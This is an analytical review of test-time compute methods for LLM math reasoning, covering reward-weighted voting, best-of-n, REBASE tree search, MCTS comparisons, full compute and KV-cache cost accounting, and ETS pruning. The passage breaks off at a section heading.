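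$$w_i = \log\frac{f_1(s_i)}{f_0(s_i)} + \log\frac{q\,(m-1)}{1-q}$$

The first term is a log-likelihood ratio, which is positive if the score is more typical of correct solutions and negative if it is more typical of wrong ones. The second term measures the policy model's reliability on the question. It is the same for every vote, but it doesn't cancel, because the answers have different numbers of votes.

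If the score is a calibrated probability, so that 80% of the solutions scored 0.8 are correct, the weight in the formula becomes $\log\frac{s}{1-s} + \log(m-1)$ by Bayes' rule. This weight is zero at s = 1/m. With five different answers (m = 5), a solution scored below 0.2 is less likely to be correct than a random pick among the five, so its vote should count against its answer.

Weighting by raw scores cannot make a low-scoring solution count against its answer, since a score of 0.1 still adds 0.1. Ten solutions that repeat one bad argument and score 0.1 each total 1.0, which beats a single solution scored 0.9. Under the derived weights, again with five answers, the ten votes are worth about −0.8 each and the single vote about +3.6, so repeating a bad argument makes its answer less likely to win.

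The reliability term also appears in work on combining different models. Ai, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Majority Voting*, derive it as the best weight when only each voter's accuracy is known. If all voters are equally accurate, as in their example of repeated sampling from one model, the weights are equal and majority voting is optimal. This is compatible with the result of Kuang and colleagues, because a PRM score may distinguish between solutions from the same model, which average accuracy cannot do.

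Experiments without a reward model fit this account. *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports results for accuracy-weighted voting in 60 settings where the voters used different prompt templates. Weighting added an average of 4.4 points in the seven settings where the voters' accuracies differed most, and 1.1 points in the other 53. With ordinary repeated sampling, the effect ranged from −0.7 to +1.8 points. These figures are optimistic because the weights were estimated on the same questions used to test them.

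Other signals can replace the PRM. *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency* (2026) describes cutting a solution off partway, regenerating the rest, and weighting an answer by how often it recurs. For questions with two possible answers, its theorem gives conditions under which this method recovers a correct answer that majority voting would lose, including that correct answers recur more often than wrong ones. The regenerated text may also contain an answer missing from the original sample, which an ordinary weighted vote could not return. The method requires generating more text.

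### Learning the weights from labelled questions

Nobody knows $f_1$, $f_0$ or q for a new question, so Kuang and colleagues estimate the weights from a small set of questions with known answers. Their most direct method fits the two score distributions and inserts them into the formula. Two simpler methods keep only its general shape:

$$w_{\text{logit}}(s) = \log\frac{s}{1-s} - \log\frac{b}{1-b}, \qquad w_{\text{linear}}(s) = s - b$$

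Both use one adjustable number b, the score at which a vote changes from supporting its answer to opposing it. A search over possible values picks the b that gives the highest accuracy on the labelled questions. For every policy model examined, the best b was above zero, so some votes counted against their answers.

Linear weighting subtracts b from an answer's total once for every vote. In the marble example, the totals for the answers 6, 7 and 15 are −0.1, 0.7 and 0.6 at b = 0.3, so the correct answer, 7, wins. At b = 0.5 they are −0.7, 0.3 and 0.4, and 15 wins. A higher b penalises frequent answers with only moderate scores, so a badly chosen value can discard useful agreement.

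Kuang and colleagues tested the methods on all 35 pairings of five policy models with seven PRMs. For MATH500, they generated 112 solutions per question, used 100 labelled questions to set the weights and tested on 300 others. Logit weighting outperformed weighting by raw scores with 21.3% of the computation, averaged over the pairs. If that percentage is relative to the full 112 solutions, it equals about 24 solutions per question. On the larger MATH set, with 32 solutions per question, logit weighting needed 37.1% of the computation.

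The savings look large because accuracy hardly rises with n at this point, so gaining even half a point by sampling alone takes many more samples. At 112 solutions, logit weighting changed the average accuracy by −0.1 to +2.4 points for the five PRMs with detailed MATH500 results. The gain also requires processing a set of labelled questions once. Kuang and colleagues calculate that the computation saved over 127 user queries offsets the computation used on 100 labelled questions, but their figure leaves out the work of obtaining the correct answers.

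No rule was the most accurate for every pair of generator and reward model. When Qwen-PRM-7B scored solutions by Mistral-7B, best-of-n reached 40.0% on MATH500, logit weighting 37.6% and majority voting 29.3%. When a Llama-based PRM scored solutions by Qwen2.5-1.5B, the order reversed, with majority voting at 61.3%, logit weighting at 59.4% and best-of-n at 50.0%. Choosing a rule because it did well with another pair could lower accuracy by more than ten points.

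The direct method, which is closest to the theory, did worse than logit weighting, and the reason seems to be poor estimation. For most PRMs, the estimate of q was off by more than 0.2 on average, and the score distributions varied considerably between questions. When Kuang and colleagues replaced the PRM scores with artificial ones drawn from the same distributions for every question, the direct method scored 57.1%, against 55.8% for logit weighting. They also computed ideal weights for each question using its correct answer, which a real system would not have. Those weights beat logit weighting by 4.4 to 7.0 points on MATH500, but Kuang and colleagues could not train a model to predict them.

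### Worst cases for each rule

Di and colleagues examine what each rule can guarantee. They measure regret, the difference in true quality between the best possible answer and the one returned, on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that the regret of weighted voting can fail to approach zero however many samples it uses, even with a perfect reward model.

Their construction is simple when the weight equals the score. Suppose the correct answer has a probability of 0.1 and a true reward of 1, a second answer has a probability of 0.4 and a true reward of 0.5, and a worthless answer has a probability of 0.5 and a true reward of 0. Multiplying each probability by its reward gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0, so with enough samples the vote returns the second answer, with a regret of 0.5. Best-of-n would return the correct answer if it appeared in the sample even once.

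The construction relies on partial credit. A mathematics answer is either right or wrong, so a perfect reward model would score every wrong answer 0, and score-weighted voting would also succeed once a single correct solution appeared. On benchmarks such as MATH500, weighted voting can fail when the reward model gives wrong answers substantial scores, a case the theorem does not cover because it assumes a perfect reward model.

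Best-of-n has the opposite weakness. Di and colleagues prove that once n is large enough that the correct answer is likely to appear, the worst-case regret of best-of-n grows in proportion to $\sqrt{n}$ times the reward model's typical error, until it reaches a constant. Each new sample is another chance to draw a wrong solution that the reward model overrates. Nguyen and colleagues show that if scores are normally distributed, then as n grows, the answer with the single highest score is eventually the one whose scores vary most, whatever its average score or frequency. Real scores usually have an upper limit, so this result will not hold exactly, but best-of-n still depends on the extremes of the score distribution.

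Di and colleagues propose a combination they call best-of-majority, which discards every answer whose share of the votes is below a threshold and returns the remaining answer with the highest average score. In the marble example, requiring two votes removes 15, and the correct answer, 7, then wins with an average score of 0.65 against 0.27 for 6. With a suitable threshold, the worst-case regret no longer grows with n.

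They tested this on MATH500 with 500 solutions per question from Qwen3-4B-Instruct. Best-of-n reached 83.6%, majority voting 86.4% and best-of-majority between 86.0% and 87.4%, depending on the threshold. The best threshold beat majority voting by five problems out of 500, and they compared thresholds on the test problems themselves. The advantage over best-of-n is more convincing, because every threshold they tried beat it by at least 2.4 points.

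### Voting after a reward-balanced search

The theory above assumes that solutions are independent, but many of REBASE's finished solutions share early steps, so a mistake in one shared step can affect several votes. The PRM's scores during the search also influence how many votes each answer gets.

Weighted voting after REBASE therefore uses the reward model twice, once to guide the search and once to weight the votes. Suppose two prefixes score 0.8 and 0.6. At a balance temperature of 0.1, the higher-scoring prefix gets $e^{0.2/0.1}$, or about 7.4, times as many children before rounding. If two finished solutions have those scores, the higher-scoring one gets only 0.8/0.6, or about 1.33, times the vote weight. The search favors the higher score much more strongly than the vote does, and it can do so at every step. If the gap of 0.2 persists for two rounds, the factor before rounding is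 about 55.

After repeated sampling, the number of votes for an answer depends only on the policy model, but after REBASE it also depends heavily on the PRM, even if the votes are unweighted. Weighting the votes by their final scores adds new information only to the extent that those scores differ from the ones that guided the search. If the PRM overrates a wrong line of reasoning, the search gives it extra votes and the weighting makes each of them count for more. The optimal weights of Kuang and colleagues don't apply after REBASE, because they depend on each vote being an independent draw from the policy model.

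Wu and colleagues noticed that weighting helps much less after a search. They suggest that REBASE has already selected solutions with high and similar scores, which leaves the weights little to distinguish. Their MATH500 accuracies, in per cent, show the effect. The last two columns give the advantage of weighted over majority voting in percentage points:

| Policy model | Solution budget | Majority | Best-of-n | Weighted | Advantage after REBASE | Advantage after repeated sampling |
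|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 32 | 44.1 | 45.4 | 45.0 | +0.9 | +3.6 |
| Llemma-7B | 32 | 46.1 | 44.1 | 46.8 | +0.7 | +2.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 32 | 45.2 | 45.5 | 43.7 | −1.5 | +4.1 |
| Llemma-34B | 8 | 43.9 | 43.6 | 42.9 | −1.0 | +1.1 |

Each rule scores highest for at least one of the four models. Averaged over all four, majority voting scores 44.8%, best-of-n 44.7% and weighted voting 44.6%. After REBASE, weighted voting beats majority voting for only two of the models, although Wu and colleagues write that it consistently dominates majority voting in their experiments. The differences are also small for a test of 500 problems. Weighting lowers Llama3-8B's score by 1.5 points, which is seven or eight problems, but the same model achieved its best MATH result, 47.4%, using weighted voting with 128 solutions.

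The ranking of the methods was more consistent on GSM8K. After REBASE, weighted voting came first for three models and tied with best-of-n for Llemma-34B. It beat majority voting by 0.8 to 1.2 points, which for each model was less than half its lead after repeated sampling.

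## What did the first experiments find?

In the first experiments with REBASE, Wu and colleagues found that it solved more competition problems than repeated sampling. With each of two 7-billion-parameter models, it did so using only about a seventh of the compute. The advantage was much smaller on grade-school problems. A small model generating many solutions also often beat a large model generating few, until more solutions stopped improving the small model's results.

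Wu and colleagues posted the first version on 1 August 2024 and the final one on 3 March 2025, and presented the work that April at ICLR, a machine-learning conference. Their comparisons between methods are still informative, but the language models they tested are now old. The best configuration in their tables scored 49.2% on MATH500, whereas Di and colleagues got 86.4% from majority voting with Qwen3-4B, which has fewer parameters than any model in those tables.

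### Models and measurements

In one set of experiments, Wu and colleagues varied the size of the policy model and kept the inference strategy fixed. They fine-tuned five general-purpose Pythia models, ranging from 410 million to 12 billion parameters, on grade-school problems only and tested them on GSM8K.

The other set compared strategies on MATH500 and GSM8K. The policy models were Llemma-7B, Llemma-34B and the general-purpose Mistral-7B, and a later version of the paper added Llama3-8B-Instruct. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned Llemma-34B on the Math-Shepherd data to make a single PRM, which scored the solutions of every policy model. Using one PRM keeps the comparisons between policy models consistent, but it does not test how REBASE performs with a weaker or stronger PRM. The balance temperature was 0.1 throughout.

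The FLOP counts include the policy model's text generation but not the reward model's computation. Wu and colleagues averaged several runs of each configuration, but their tables don't show how much the results varied.

### REBASE against repeated sampling

The main result compares a small number of REBASE solutions with a larger number of independent ones. Both methods choose the answer by weighted voting, and the accuracies are for MATH500:

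| Policy model | Method | Solutions | Compute (10¹⁴ FLOPs) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | Repeated sampling | 256 | 8.70 | 42.8% |
| Mistral-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.36 | 45.0% |
| Llemma-7B | Repeated sampling | 256 | 10.0 | 45.5% |
| Llemma-7B | REBASE | 32 | 1.48 | 46.8% |
| Llemma-34B | Repeated sampling | 64 | 12.1 | 46.7% |
| Llemma-34B | REBASE | 32 | 7.08 | 49.2% |

Repeated sampling used 6.4 times as much compute as REBASE with Mistral-7B, 6.8 times as much with Llemma-7B and 1.7 times as much with Llemma-34B, and it was less accurate each time.

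The ratios for the 7-billion-parameter models are so large partly because repeated sampling had almost stopped improving. With Llemma-7B, going from 32 to 256 independent solutions raised accuracy only from 43.5% to 45.5%. When accuracy rises this slowly, repeated sampling needs much more compute to close even a small gap. REBASE's lead is 1.3 points, or six or seven problems out of 500, which is within the noise of a test this size. The experiment is therefore good evidence that 32 REBASE solutions do about as well as 256 independent ones, and weaker evidence that they do better.

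The next table compares the methods at equal solution budgets, which avoids the flat part of the curve. It again uses weighted voting, with 32 solutions for the first three models and 8 for Llemma-34B. The last two columns show how much more compute REBASE used than repeated sampling.

| Policy model | MATH500: sampling → REBASE | GSM8K: sampling → REBASE | Extra compute, MATH500 | Extra compute, GSM8K |
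|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 39.7 → 45.0 (+5.3) | 89.1 → 89.8 (+0.7) | 25% | 9% |
| Llama3-8B | 39.5 → 43.7 (+4.2) | 88.6 → 89.1 (+0.5) | 41% | 8% |
| Llemma-7B | 43.5 → 46.8 (+3.3) | 85.4 → 87.3 (+1.9) | 18% | 12% |
| Llemma-34B | 41.0 → 42.9 (+1.9) | 86.0 → 86.9 (+0.9) | 16% | 10% |

All eight differences favour REBASE, and that consistency is stronger evidence than any single difference. REBASE's extra compute explains little of its advantage on MATH500. Llemma-7B gained about 0.7 points each time the number of independent solutions doubled between 32 and 256, so 18% more solutions would have added roughly 0.2 points.

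Wu and colleagues don't explain what uses the extra compute. Rounding may have given some rounds more children than the budget allowed, or the PRM may have steered the search towards longer solutions.

In the first version of the paper, Wu and colleagues concluded that weaker models gain more from tree search, but the MATH500 column gives this only weak support. With greedy decoding, the four models scored 28.6%, 29.6%, 30.0% and 33.0%, in the order of the table, and the gains from REBASE shrink as these scores rise. However, Llemma-34B, the strongest model, had only a quarter as many solutions as the others. REBASE brought it to 49.2% with 32 solutions, 2.5 points above repeated sampling with 64. Its gain at a budget of 32 was therefore probably at least 2.5 points, not far below Llemma-7B's 3.3. The rest of the pattern depends on three models whose greedy accuracies lie within 1.4 points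 of one another.

With Llama3-8B, repeated sampling scored lower than REBASE on MATH500 even with a larger budget. Its best result was 41.9%, using best-of-n on 256 solutions, while REBASE reached 47.4% with 128. Wu and colleagues suggest that REBASE in effect samples from a policy more likely to reach the right answer, which would raise the limit that voting accuracy approaches as the number of solutions grows. They leave a formal analysis to future work.

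### Easy and hard problems

REBASE improved accuracy over repeated sampling by an average of 3.7 points on MATH500 and 1.0 point on GSM8K. GSM8K left less room for improvement because repeated sampling already solved 85% to 89% of its problems. REBASE removed an average of 6% of repeated sampling's errors on MATH500 and 8% on GSM8K, so the smaller gain on GSM8K doesn't show that the search works less well on easy problems. For a user, the gain is still small, since weighted voting without REBASE had already raised Llemma-7B's accuracy on GSM8K from 68.5% with greedy decoding to 85.4%.

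Wu and colleagues got better evidence by splitting the MATH test into easy problems (levels 1 and 2) and hard ones (levels 3 to 5). They tested both Llemma models with between 2 and 64 solutions. REBASE and repeated sampling did about equally well on the easy problems, but REBASE did clearly better on the hard ones. Both models still got more than a quarter of the easy problems wrong, so a lack of room for improvement can't explain why the two methods did similarly well there.

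One possible reason is that easy problems have short solutions, which give the search fewer chances to drop a bad prefix. Another is that the PRM may give high scores to the policy model's mistakes on easy problems. The experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. It also plots accuracy against the number of solutions instead of compute, which slightly favours REBASE. The results for each group are noisier than those for the full test because each group contains fewer problems.

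### A test on programming

Wu and colleagues also tried REBASE on MBPP, a benchmark of basic Python programming tasks, as part of their experiments with Llama3-8B-Instruct. The pass rates are in per cent:

| Solutions | Repeated sampling | REBASE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 63.0 | 69.6 | +6.6 |
| 16 | 69.4 | 72.4 | +3.0 |
| 32 | 72.4 | 75.8 | +3.4 |
| 64 | 79.0 | 81.4 | +2.4 |

REBASE used 4% to 9% more compute than repeated sampling for the same number of programs. With 8 programs it did about as well as repeated sampling with 16, and with 16 it equalled repeated sampling with 32. But with 32 programs it passed 75.8% of the tasks, while repeated sampling with 64 passed 79.0%.

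The search here was much simpler than on mathematics. Wu and colleagues ran a single round of REBASE, scoring the partial programs once and dividing the continuations among them. The programs were short, about 60 tokens each when estimated from the listed compute with the usual FLOP approximation.

They don't state how they chose one program from each set, and voting is awkward because two correct programs rarely have the same text. If a task counted as solved when any of the programs passed its tests, the table reports pass@n, which would show that REBASE is more likely to produce at least one correct program, but not that a user without the tests could find it. They also don't name a separate reward model for code, and the one they describe was trained on mathematics solutions. These results make it plausible that the method works outside mathematics, but they are described in too little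 detail to establish it.

### The best model size for a given budget

In the Pythia experiments, weighted voting over repeated samples improved every model's accuracy at first, but accuracy then levelled off. The small models were best at low compute budgets because they could write many solutions with the compute a large model needed for one. Their accuracy levelled off at a lower point, so the larger models overtook them as the budget grew.

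Wu and colleagues summarised this with a line fitted to the best model size at each budget, where C is the number of FLOPs per question and N the number of parameters:

$$\log_{10} C = 1.19 \log_{10} N + 2.03$$

Solving for N gives the best model size for a given budget C. For a budget of 2⁴¹ FLOPs, log₁₀ C is 12.34, so log₁₀ N is (12.34 − 2.03)/1.19, or 8.67, and N is about 0.46 billion. Dividing the budget by 2N gives the number of tokens the model can write. The last column shows how many 164-token solutions that allows, using the length implied by the compute listed for a GSM8K solution from Llemma-7B.

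| Budget | Best size | Tokens | Solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2⁴¹ FLOPs (2.2 × 10¹²) | 0.46 billion | 2,400 | 14 |
| 2⁴⁴ FLOPs (1.8 × 10¹³) | 2.7 billion | 3,300 | 20 |
| 2⁴⁷ FLOPs (1.4 × 10¹⁴) | 15 billion | 4,600 | 28 |

Each row has eight times the budget of the one above. From one row to the next, the best model becomes 5.7 times larger, while the amount of text grows only 1.4 times. Based on the line, most of a budget increase should go to a larger model and only a little to more solutions.

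This is compatible with the finding that small models often do better for the same amount of compute. One solution from the 12-billion-parameter Pythia takes about 3.9 × 10¹² FLOPs, and according to the line, the best use of that much compute is about 16 solutions from a model with 0.76 billion parameters. Voting over a moderate number of solutions is more accurate than taking a single solution from a much larger model, but after a few dozen solutions the larger model is the better use of compute.

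The line summarizes results from five models of one family on one benchmark. Its value of 15 billion parameters for the highest budget is an extrapolation, because the largest Pythia model tested had 12 billion. The line also describes voting after repeated sampling, so the best model sizes for REBASE could be different.

The smaller Llemma model also leads at low compute budgets and falls behind at high ones, though the crossover comes at a different budget. With repeated sampling and weighted voting on MATH500, Llemma-7B scored 43.5% using 1.25 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, while Llemma-34B scored 41.0% using 1.52 × 10¹⁴. When each model had roughly eight times as much compute, Llemma-34B led by 46.7% to 45.5%. Wu and colleagues place the crossover at 128 solutions from Llemma-7B, which take about 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. They also estimate that Llemma-7B needs about half the compute of Llemma-34B for comparable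 accuracy, but this can hold only below the crossover.

Snell et al. reached a related result at about the same time in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally Can Be More Effective than Scaling Parameters*. On problems that a small model already solved some of the time, it could, with equal FLOPs, outperform a model 14 times larger.

This condition matters because a fitted line averages over problems of very different difficulty. *Understanding Inference Scaling Laws for Mixtures of LLMs* proves that, for any single problem, it is most efficient to sample only from the model with the highest chance of success per unit of compute. Suppose a small model uses one unit of compute per solution and a large model uses five. If the small model solves a problem 10% of the time and the large one 40%, the small model is more efficient, at 10% per unit against 8%. On a harder problem, with success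 rates of 1% and 20%, the large model is four times as efficient, so neither model is best for both problems. In the same paper, pooling samples from weak and strong models beat the best single-model strategy by over 5% at equal compute.

Imperfect scoring also limits how far a small model can catch up. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* analyses a system that keeps sampling until a solution passes a check. If the check sometimes passes wrong solutions, more sampling doesn't make a passing solution more likely to be correct, so accuracy has an upper limit at any budget. With a check that passes every correct solution and 5% of the wrong ones, about 90% of passing solutions are correct if the model is right 30% of the time, but only 51% are if it is right 5% of the time.

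### The comparison with Monte Carlo tree search

Wu and colleagues report that MCTS did worse than repeated sampling at every budget, and therefore worse than REBASE. Their explanation, "costly rollouts", conflicts with the appendix, where the PRM replaces rollouts. Both the explanation and the statement about the PRM were added after the first version of the paper.

If the appendix is right, their MCTS generated at most 66, 134 and 270 steps in its three settings, which used 32, 64 and 128 expansions. The question received 4, 8 or 16 children, and every other expanded prefix received two. For problems that take eight steps, this is about as much text as 8, 17 and 34 complete solutions. These are ordinary amounts of text, which again suggests that the search's accuracy was low because of the prefixes it chose.

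That choice depends heavily on the exploration constant, which Wu and colleagues set to 1; they reported no other value. In the earlier example with ten parent visits, a constant of 1 sent the next descent to the lower-quality child. With a constant of 0.1, it would go to the better child, by 0.85 to 0.65. PRM scores between 0 and 1 rarely differ by enough to outweigh the exploration bonus at a constant of 1, so a lower constant might have let the search finish more solutions.

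Later work confirms that such details can decide the result. Ugadiarov, Kuratov and colleagues found in *Revisiting Tree Search for LLMs* that a tree search modelled on AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, became less accurate on GSM8K as its budget grew. They then changed how the search chose what to explore, partly by adding sequential halving, which tries a set of candidates, drops the worse half and divides the next part of the budget among the rest. After these changes, accuracy rose with the budget, using the same language model and no further training.

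In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, REBASE beat one implementation of MCTS at three settings, with two policy models on one benchmark. These results don't show that rollouts caused MCTS to do worse, or that REBASE would beat a well-tuned MCTS. A fairer test would vary the exploration constant and count how many solutions each search finished.

### What "Pareto-optimal" covers

Wu and colleagues call REBASE Pareto-optimal because it had the best accuracy at every compute budget they tested. On MATH500 with the Llemma models, they compared it with repeated sampling and the MCTS just described. On GSM8K they compared it only with repeated sampling, leaving out MCTS because of its poor results on MATH. The tests with Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B also had no MCTS baseline.

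The comparison includes no beam search and no method that stops sampling early on easy questions. It also tests only one balance temperature and one PRM, so a different version of REBASE might do better. "Cost" means the policy model's FLOPs, so the results don't show how REBASE compares on waiting time or memory.

There is a small exception even among the tested methods. With best-of-n selection, Mistral-7B scored 89.4% on GSM8K using either REBASE or repeated sampling, but REBASE used 9% more compute. With weighted voting, REBASE scored 89.8%, so the exception applies to best-of-n selection and not to the model's best result.

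Wu and colleagues broadened their claim about model size between publications. In their 2024 NeurIPS workshop abstract, they wrote that Llemma-7B with REBASE beat Llemma-34B with standard majority voting at every budget. In the ICLR abstract, they wrote that the same setup beat Llemma-34B "across all tested inference strategies". Those strategies included REBASE, which brought Llemma-34B to 49.2% and Llemma-7B to 46.8% with 32 solutions each.

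The larger model used 4.8 times as much compute for that result, so neither configuration was better on both accuracy and compute. The figures fit a more limited statement in the body of the paper, that the 7-billion-parameter model is "typically" the best size for REBASE on MATH. Llemma-34B needed 64 independent solutions and 12.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs to reach 46.7%, while Llemma-7B with REBASE reached 46.8% with about an eighth of the compute.

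## What does the search cost when everything is counted?

The published compute figures for REBASE count only the text that the policy model generates. They omit the PRM's processing of that text, the memory both models need for every open branch, and the delay at each step until all branches finish. In the original experiments with 7-billion-parameter models, counting the PRM raises the estimated compute about sixfold. REBASE still needs only about a seventh as much compute as repeated sampling with weighted voting, but it needs almost as much as repeated sampling with majority voting, which uses no reward model.

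### What the published figures leave out

Wu and colleagues list 3.92 × 10¹² FLOPs for one MATH solution from Llemma-7B and 19.0 × 10¹² for one from Llemma-34B. Each figure matches the compute needed to generate about 280 tokens, which leaves none for the 34-billion-parameter PRM. Reading a solution of that length with the PRM would take another 19 × 10¹² FLOPs. Wu and colleagues also list the same compute for majority voting, best-of-n and weighted voting over the same solutions, although only majority voting works without the PRM.

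The code's README is consistent with this reading but doesn't confirm it, because it gives no formula for FLOPs. Wu and colleagues run the policy and reward models on separate servers and score independently sampled solutions with a separate script.

Processing an input token takes about as many FLOPs as generating one, because both use every parameter once. The 34B PRM therefore adds 34/7, or 4.9, times the policy model's compute when Llemma-7B generates the solutions, and doubles the total when Llemma-34B does. The last column below is an estimate on that basis, assuming the PRM processes each generated token exactly once.

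| Policy model | Method | Published (10¹⁴ FLOPs) | Estimate with PRM (10¹⁴ FLOPs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llemma-7B | 32 REBASE solutions | 1.48 | 8.7 |
| Llemma-7B | 256 sampled, majority vote | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| Llemma-7B | 256 sampled, weighted vote | 10.0 | 59 |
| Llemma-34B | 32 REBASE solutions | 7.08 | 14.2 |
| Llemma-34B | 64 sampled, majority vote | 12.1 | 12.1 |
| Llemma-34B | 64 sampled, weighted vote | 12.1 | 24.2 |

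Counting the PRM's compute doesn't change the ratios between REBASE and weighted voting, because the PRM processes all the generated text in both methods. But REBASE's compute advantage over majority voting falls from a factor of 6.8 to 1.15 with Llemma-7B, and with Llemma-34B REBASE uses more compute than majority voting.

Majority voting is also less accurate than REBASE, so cost alone doesn't decide the comparison. With Llemma-7B, it scored 41.0% on 32 independent solutions. To match REBASE's 46.8%, it would have to gain 5.8 points by going from 32 to 256 solutions, and weighted voting gained only 2.0 points over that range. The results for Llama3-8B give firmer evidence. By the same estimate, 32 REBASE solutions from that model cost 9.1 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, and 256 independent ones with a majority vote cost 9.8 × 10¹⁴. REBASE scored between 43.7% and 45.5%, depending on the voting rule, while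 repeated sampling scored at most 41.9% under any rule. At nearly equal cost, REBASE was still ahead, but its advantage was a few points of accuracy rather than a sevenfold saving in compute.

Counting all the compute also weakens the case for a small policy model. By the published figures, 32 REBASE solutions from Llemma-34B take 4.8 times as much compute as 32 from Llemma-7B. Including the PRM lowers the ratio to 1.6, because the same large PRM processes the text from both models. The larger model's extra 2.4 points of accuracy therefore require a much smaller relative increase in compute than the published figures suggest.

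### When the reward model reads a prefix twice

The estimate holds only if the PRM keeps its intermediate results between steps. If it discards them, it has to reread the question and all earlier steps each time it scores a new step. In an eight-step solution, it reads the first step eight times, the second seven times and so on, which makes 36 step-readings, or 4.5 per step.

That would bring the 32 REBASE solutions to about 34 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs. Repeated sampling with a weighted vote would still take 59 × 10¹⁴ FLOPs, because the PRM can score a finished solution in one pass, so REBASE's advantage would shrink from a factor of 6.8 to 1.7. Majority voting would use less than a third as much compute as REBASE.

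SGLang, a program for serving language models, can avoid this waste by reusing stored results for text it has already processed, and Wu and colleagues modified it to support their PRM in tree search. But the stored results take up memory, and a server that runs out has to delete some results and compute them again.

### A count that includes the reward model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Every Rollout Counts*, reported the cost of each model separately, along with the running time. Their policy model was Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and their PRM had 7 billion parameters. They ran each search on a single A100 graphics processor with 40 GB of memory. The figures are for MATH500, with compute in units of 10¹⁴ FLOPs:

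| Method | Solution budget | Policy model | PRM | Embedding model | Total | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 256 | 3.58 | 25.0 | none | 28.6 | 345 |
| DVTS | 256 | 3.79 | 26.5 | none | 30.3 | 253 |
| REBASE | 256 | 3.88 | 27.2 | none | 31.1 | 490 |
| DORA | 64 | 0.85 | 5.9 | 2.2 | 8.9 | 124 |

The PRM accounts for 87% of REBASE's compute. It is seven times the size of the policy model and uses seven times as much compute in every row, so this count also assumes that the PRM processes each token once.

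Wang and colleagues propose direction-oriented resource allocation (DORA). It uses an embedding model, which turns text into vectors, to find prefixes that follow the same line of reasoning, and gives each of them a smaller share of the budget. They report that DORA is slightly more accurate than REBASE while using 3.5 times fewer FLOPs and a quarter of the time. The savings come from producing a quarter as many solutions. Per solution, DORA uses about 15% more FLOPs than REBASE and takes about the same time, so its efficiency depends on whether 64 of its solutions are as good as 256 from REBASE.

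REBASE was the most accurate of the three methods at a budget of 256, but also the slowest. It used 9% more FLOPs than beam search but took 42% longer, and it used 3% more than DVTS but took nearly twice as long. Running time evidently depends on something that FLOPs don't measure.

### Memory for open branches

They leave out the time needed to move data. When a language model processes a token, each layer computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value, which later tokens need for attention. The model stores these lists in the KV cache so that it doesn't have to recompute them for every new token. The cache grows with every token of every open branch.

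A model with 32 layers, a width of 4,096 and two bytes per number stores 2 × 32 × 4,096 × 2 bytes of keys and values for each token, or about half a megabyte. Storing them for 256 separate solutions of 280 tokens takes about 38 GB. The weights of a 7-billion-parameter model take up 14 GB at the same precision. Many newer models need less memory for keys and values because their attention heads share them.

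To write each token, the processor has to load the model's weights and the KV cache from memory, which often takes longer than the arithmetic. It can load the weights once for a whole batch of branches, so a few extra branches add almost no time. Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-aware Test-time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, timed a 32-billion-parameter model on AIME 2025 problems using one H100 graphics processor. One solution took 273 seconds and four took 288, although four need four times the FLOPs. Larger batches eventually stopped saving additional time, and going from 32 solutions to 64 nearly doubled the total, from 1,434 to 2,816 seconds.

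Branches that share a prefix can share the cache for that prefix. If 16 branches of eight steps each split after the seventh step, the cache holds 7 + 16 = 23 steps. If they split at the first step, it holds 16 × 8 = 128. The next step takes about the same number of FLOPs in both cases.

Beam search tends towards the first kind of tree, because it keeps only a few prefixes in each round and soon all its branches descend from one or two early steps. REBASE spreads its continuations over more prefixes, so its branches separate earlier and share less. Hooper and colleagues compared beam search, DVTS and REBASE using Llemma-34B with a width of 256. The three methods needed similar numbers of FLOPs and model calls, but REBASE had a larger KV cache and took much longer. They describe three ways in which a larger cache slows the search:

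- The processor has more data to load for each token, provided that its attention code can take advantage of sharing at all.
- If the cache doesn't fit in memory, the server has to process the branches in several groups and load the model's weights again for each group.
- The server may have to delete the cache for earlier steps and recompute it later.

### Pruning the tree for shared memory

The diversity that makes REBASE slow also helps the vote. ETS, the method that Hooper and colleagues built on REBASE, tries to drop only the branches that take up memory without adding new ideas. In each round it first computes the REBASE widths. It then chooses the set S of prefixes to keep that gives the highest value of

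$$w(S) - \lambda_b\,v(S) + \lambda_d\,c(S)$$

Here w(S) is the share of the total REBASE width that the kept prefixes hold, and v(S) is the fraction of the tree's steps that they need, so a large remaining tree lowers the value. To compute c(S), ETS uses a small embedding model to cluster prefixes whose latest steps have similar meanings. The term c(S) is the fraction of clusters with at least one kept prefix, so it favours variety. The constants λ_b and λ_d set the weights of memory and variety. After pruning, ETS applies the REBASE formula again to divide the full budget among the remaining prefixes.

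Suppose prefixes P, Q and R are each three steps long and have widths of 4, 3 and 1. P and Q share their first two steps and belong to one cluster, while R shares no steps with them and has its own cluster. The tree has seven steps, and P and Q use four of them. With λ_b = 1 and no cluster term, keeping all three prefixes scores 1 − 1 = 0 and keeping only P and Q scores 7/8 − 4/7 = 0.30, so ETS drops R. Adding the cluster term with λ_d = 1 changes the scores to 1.00 and 0.80, so ETS keeps R. If λ_b then rises to 2, the scores become 0 and 0.23, and ETS drops R again.

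The memory saved by dropping one prefix depends on which others stay, so the program has to consider whole subsets. Dropping P alone frees one step, while dropping both P and Q frees four. Hooper and colleagues therefore treat the choice as an integer linear program, a standard optimisation problem with yes-or-no variables, and solve it with existing software.

On MATH500 with Llemma-34B, ETS reduced the KV cache by a factor of 1.2 at a width of 16, 1.5 at 64 and 1.8 at 256. At the largest width, ETS answered 1.4 times as many questions as REBASE in the same time. Accuracy hardly changed, partly because λ_b was set to the highest value that lowered accuracy by no more than 0.2%. The paper describes no separate set of problems for choosing that value. The cluster term contributed little. Without it, ETS still reduced the cache by a factor of 1.7 at a width of 256, with the same accuracy, and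 at a width of 16 it saved slightly more memory than the full method.

### Waiting at every step

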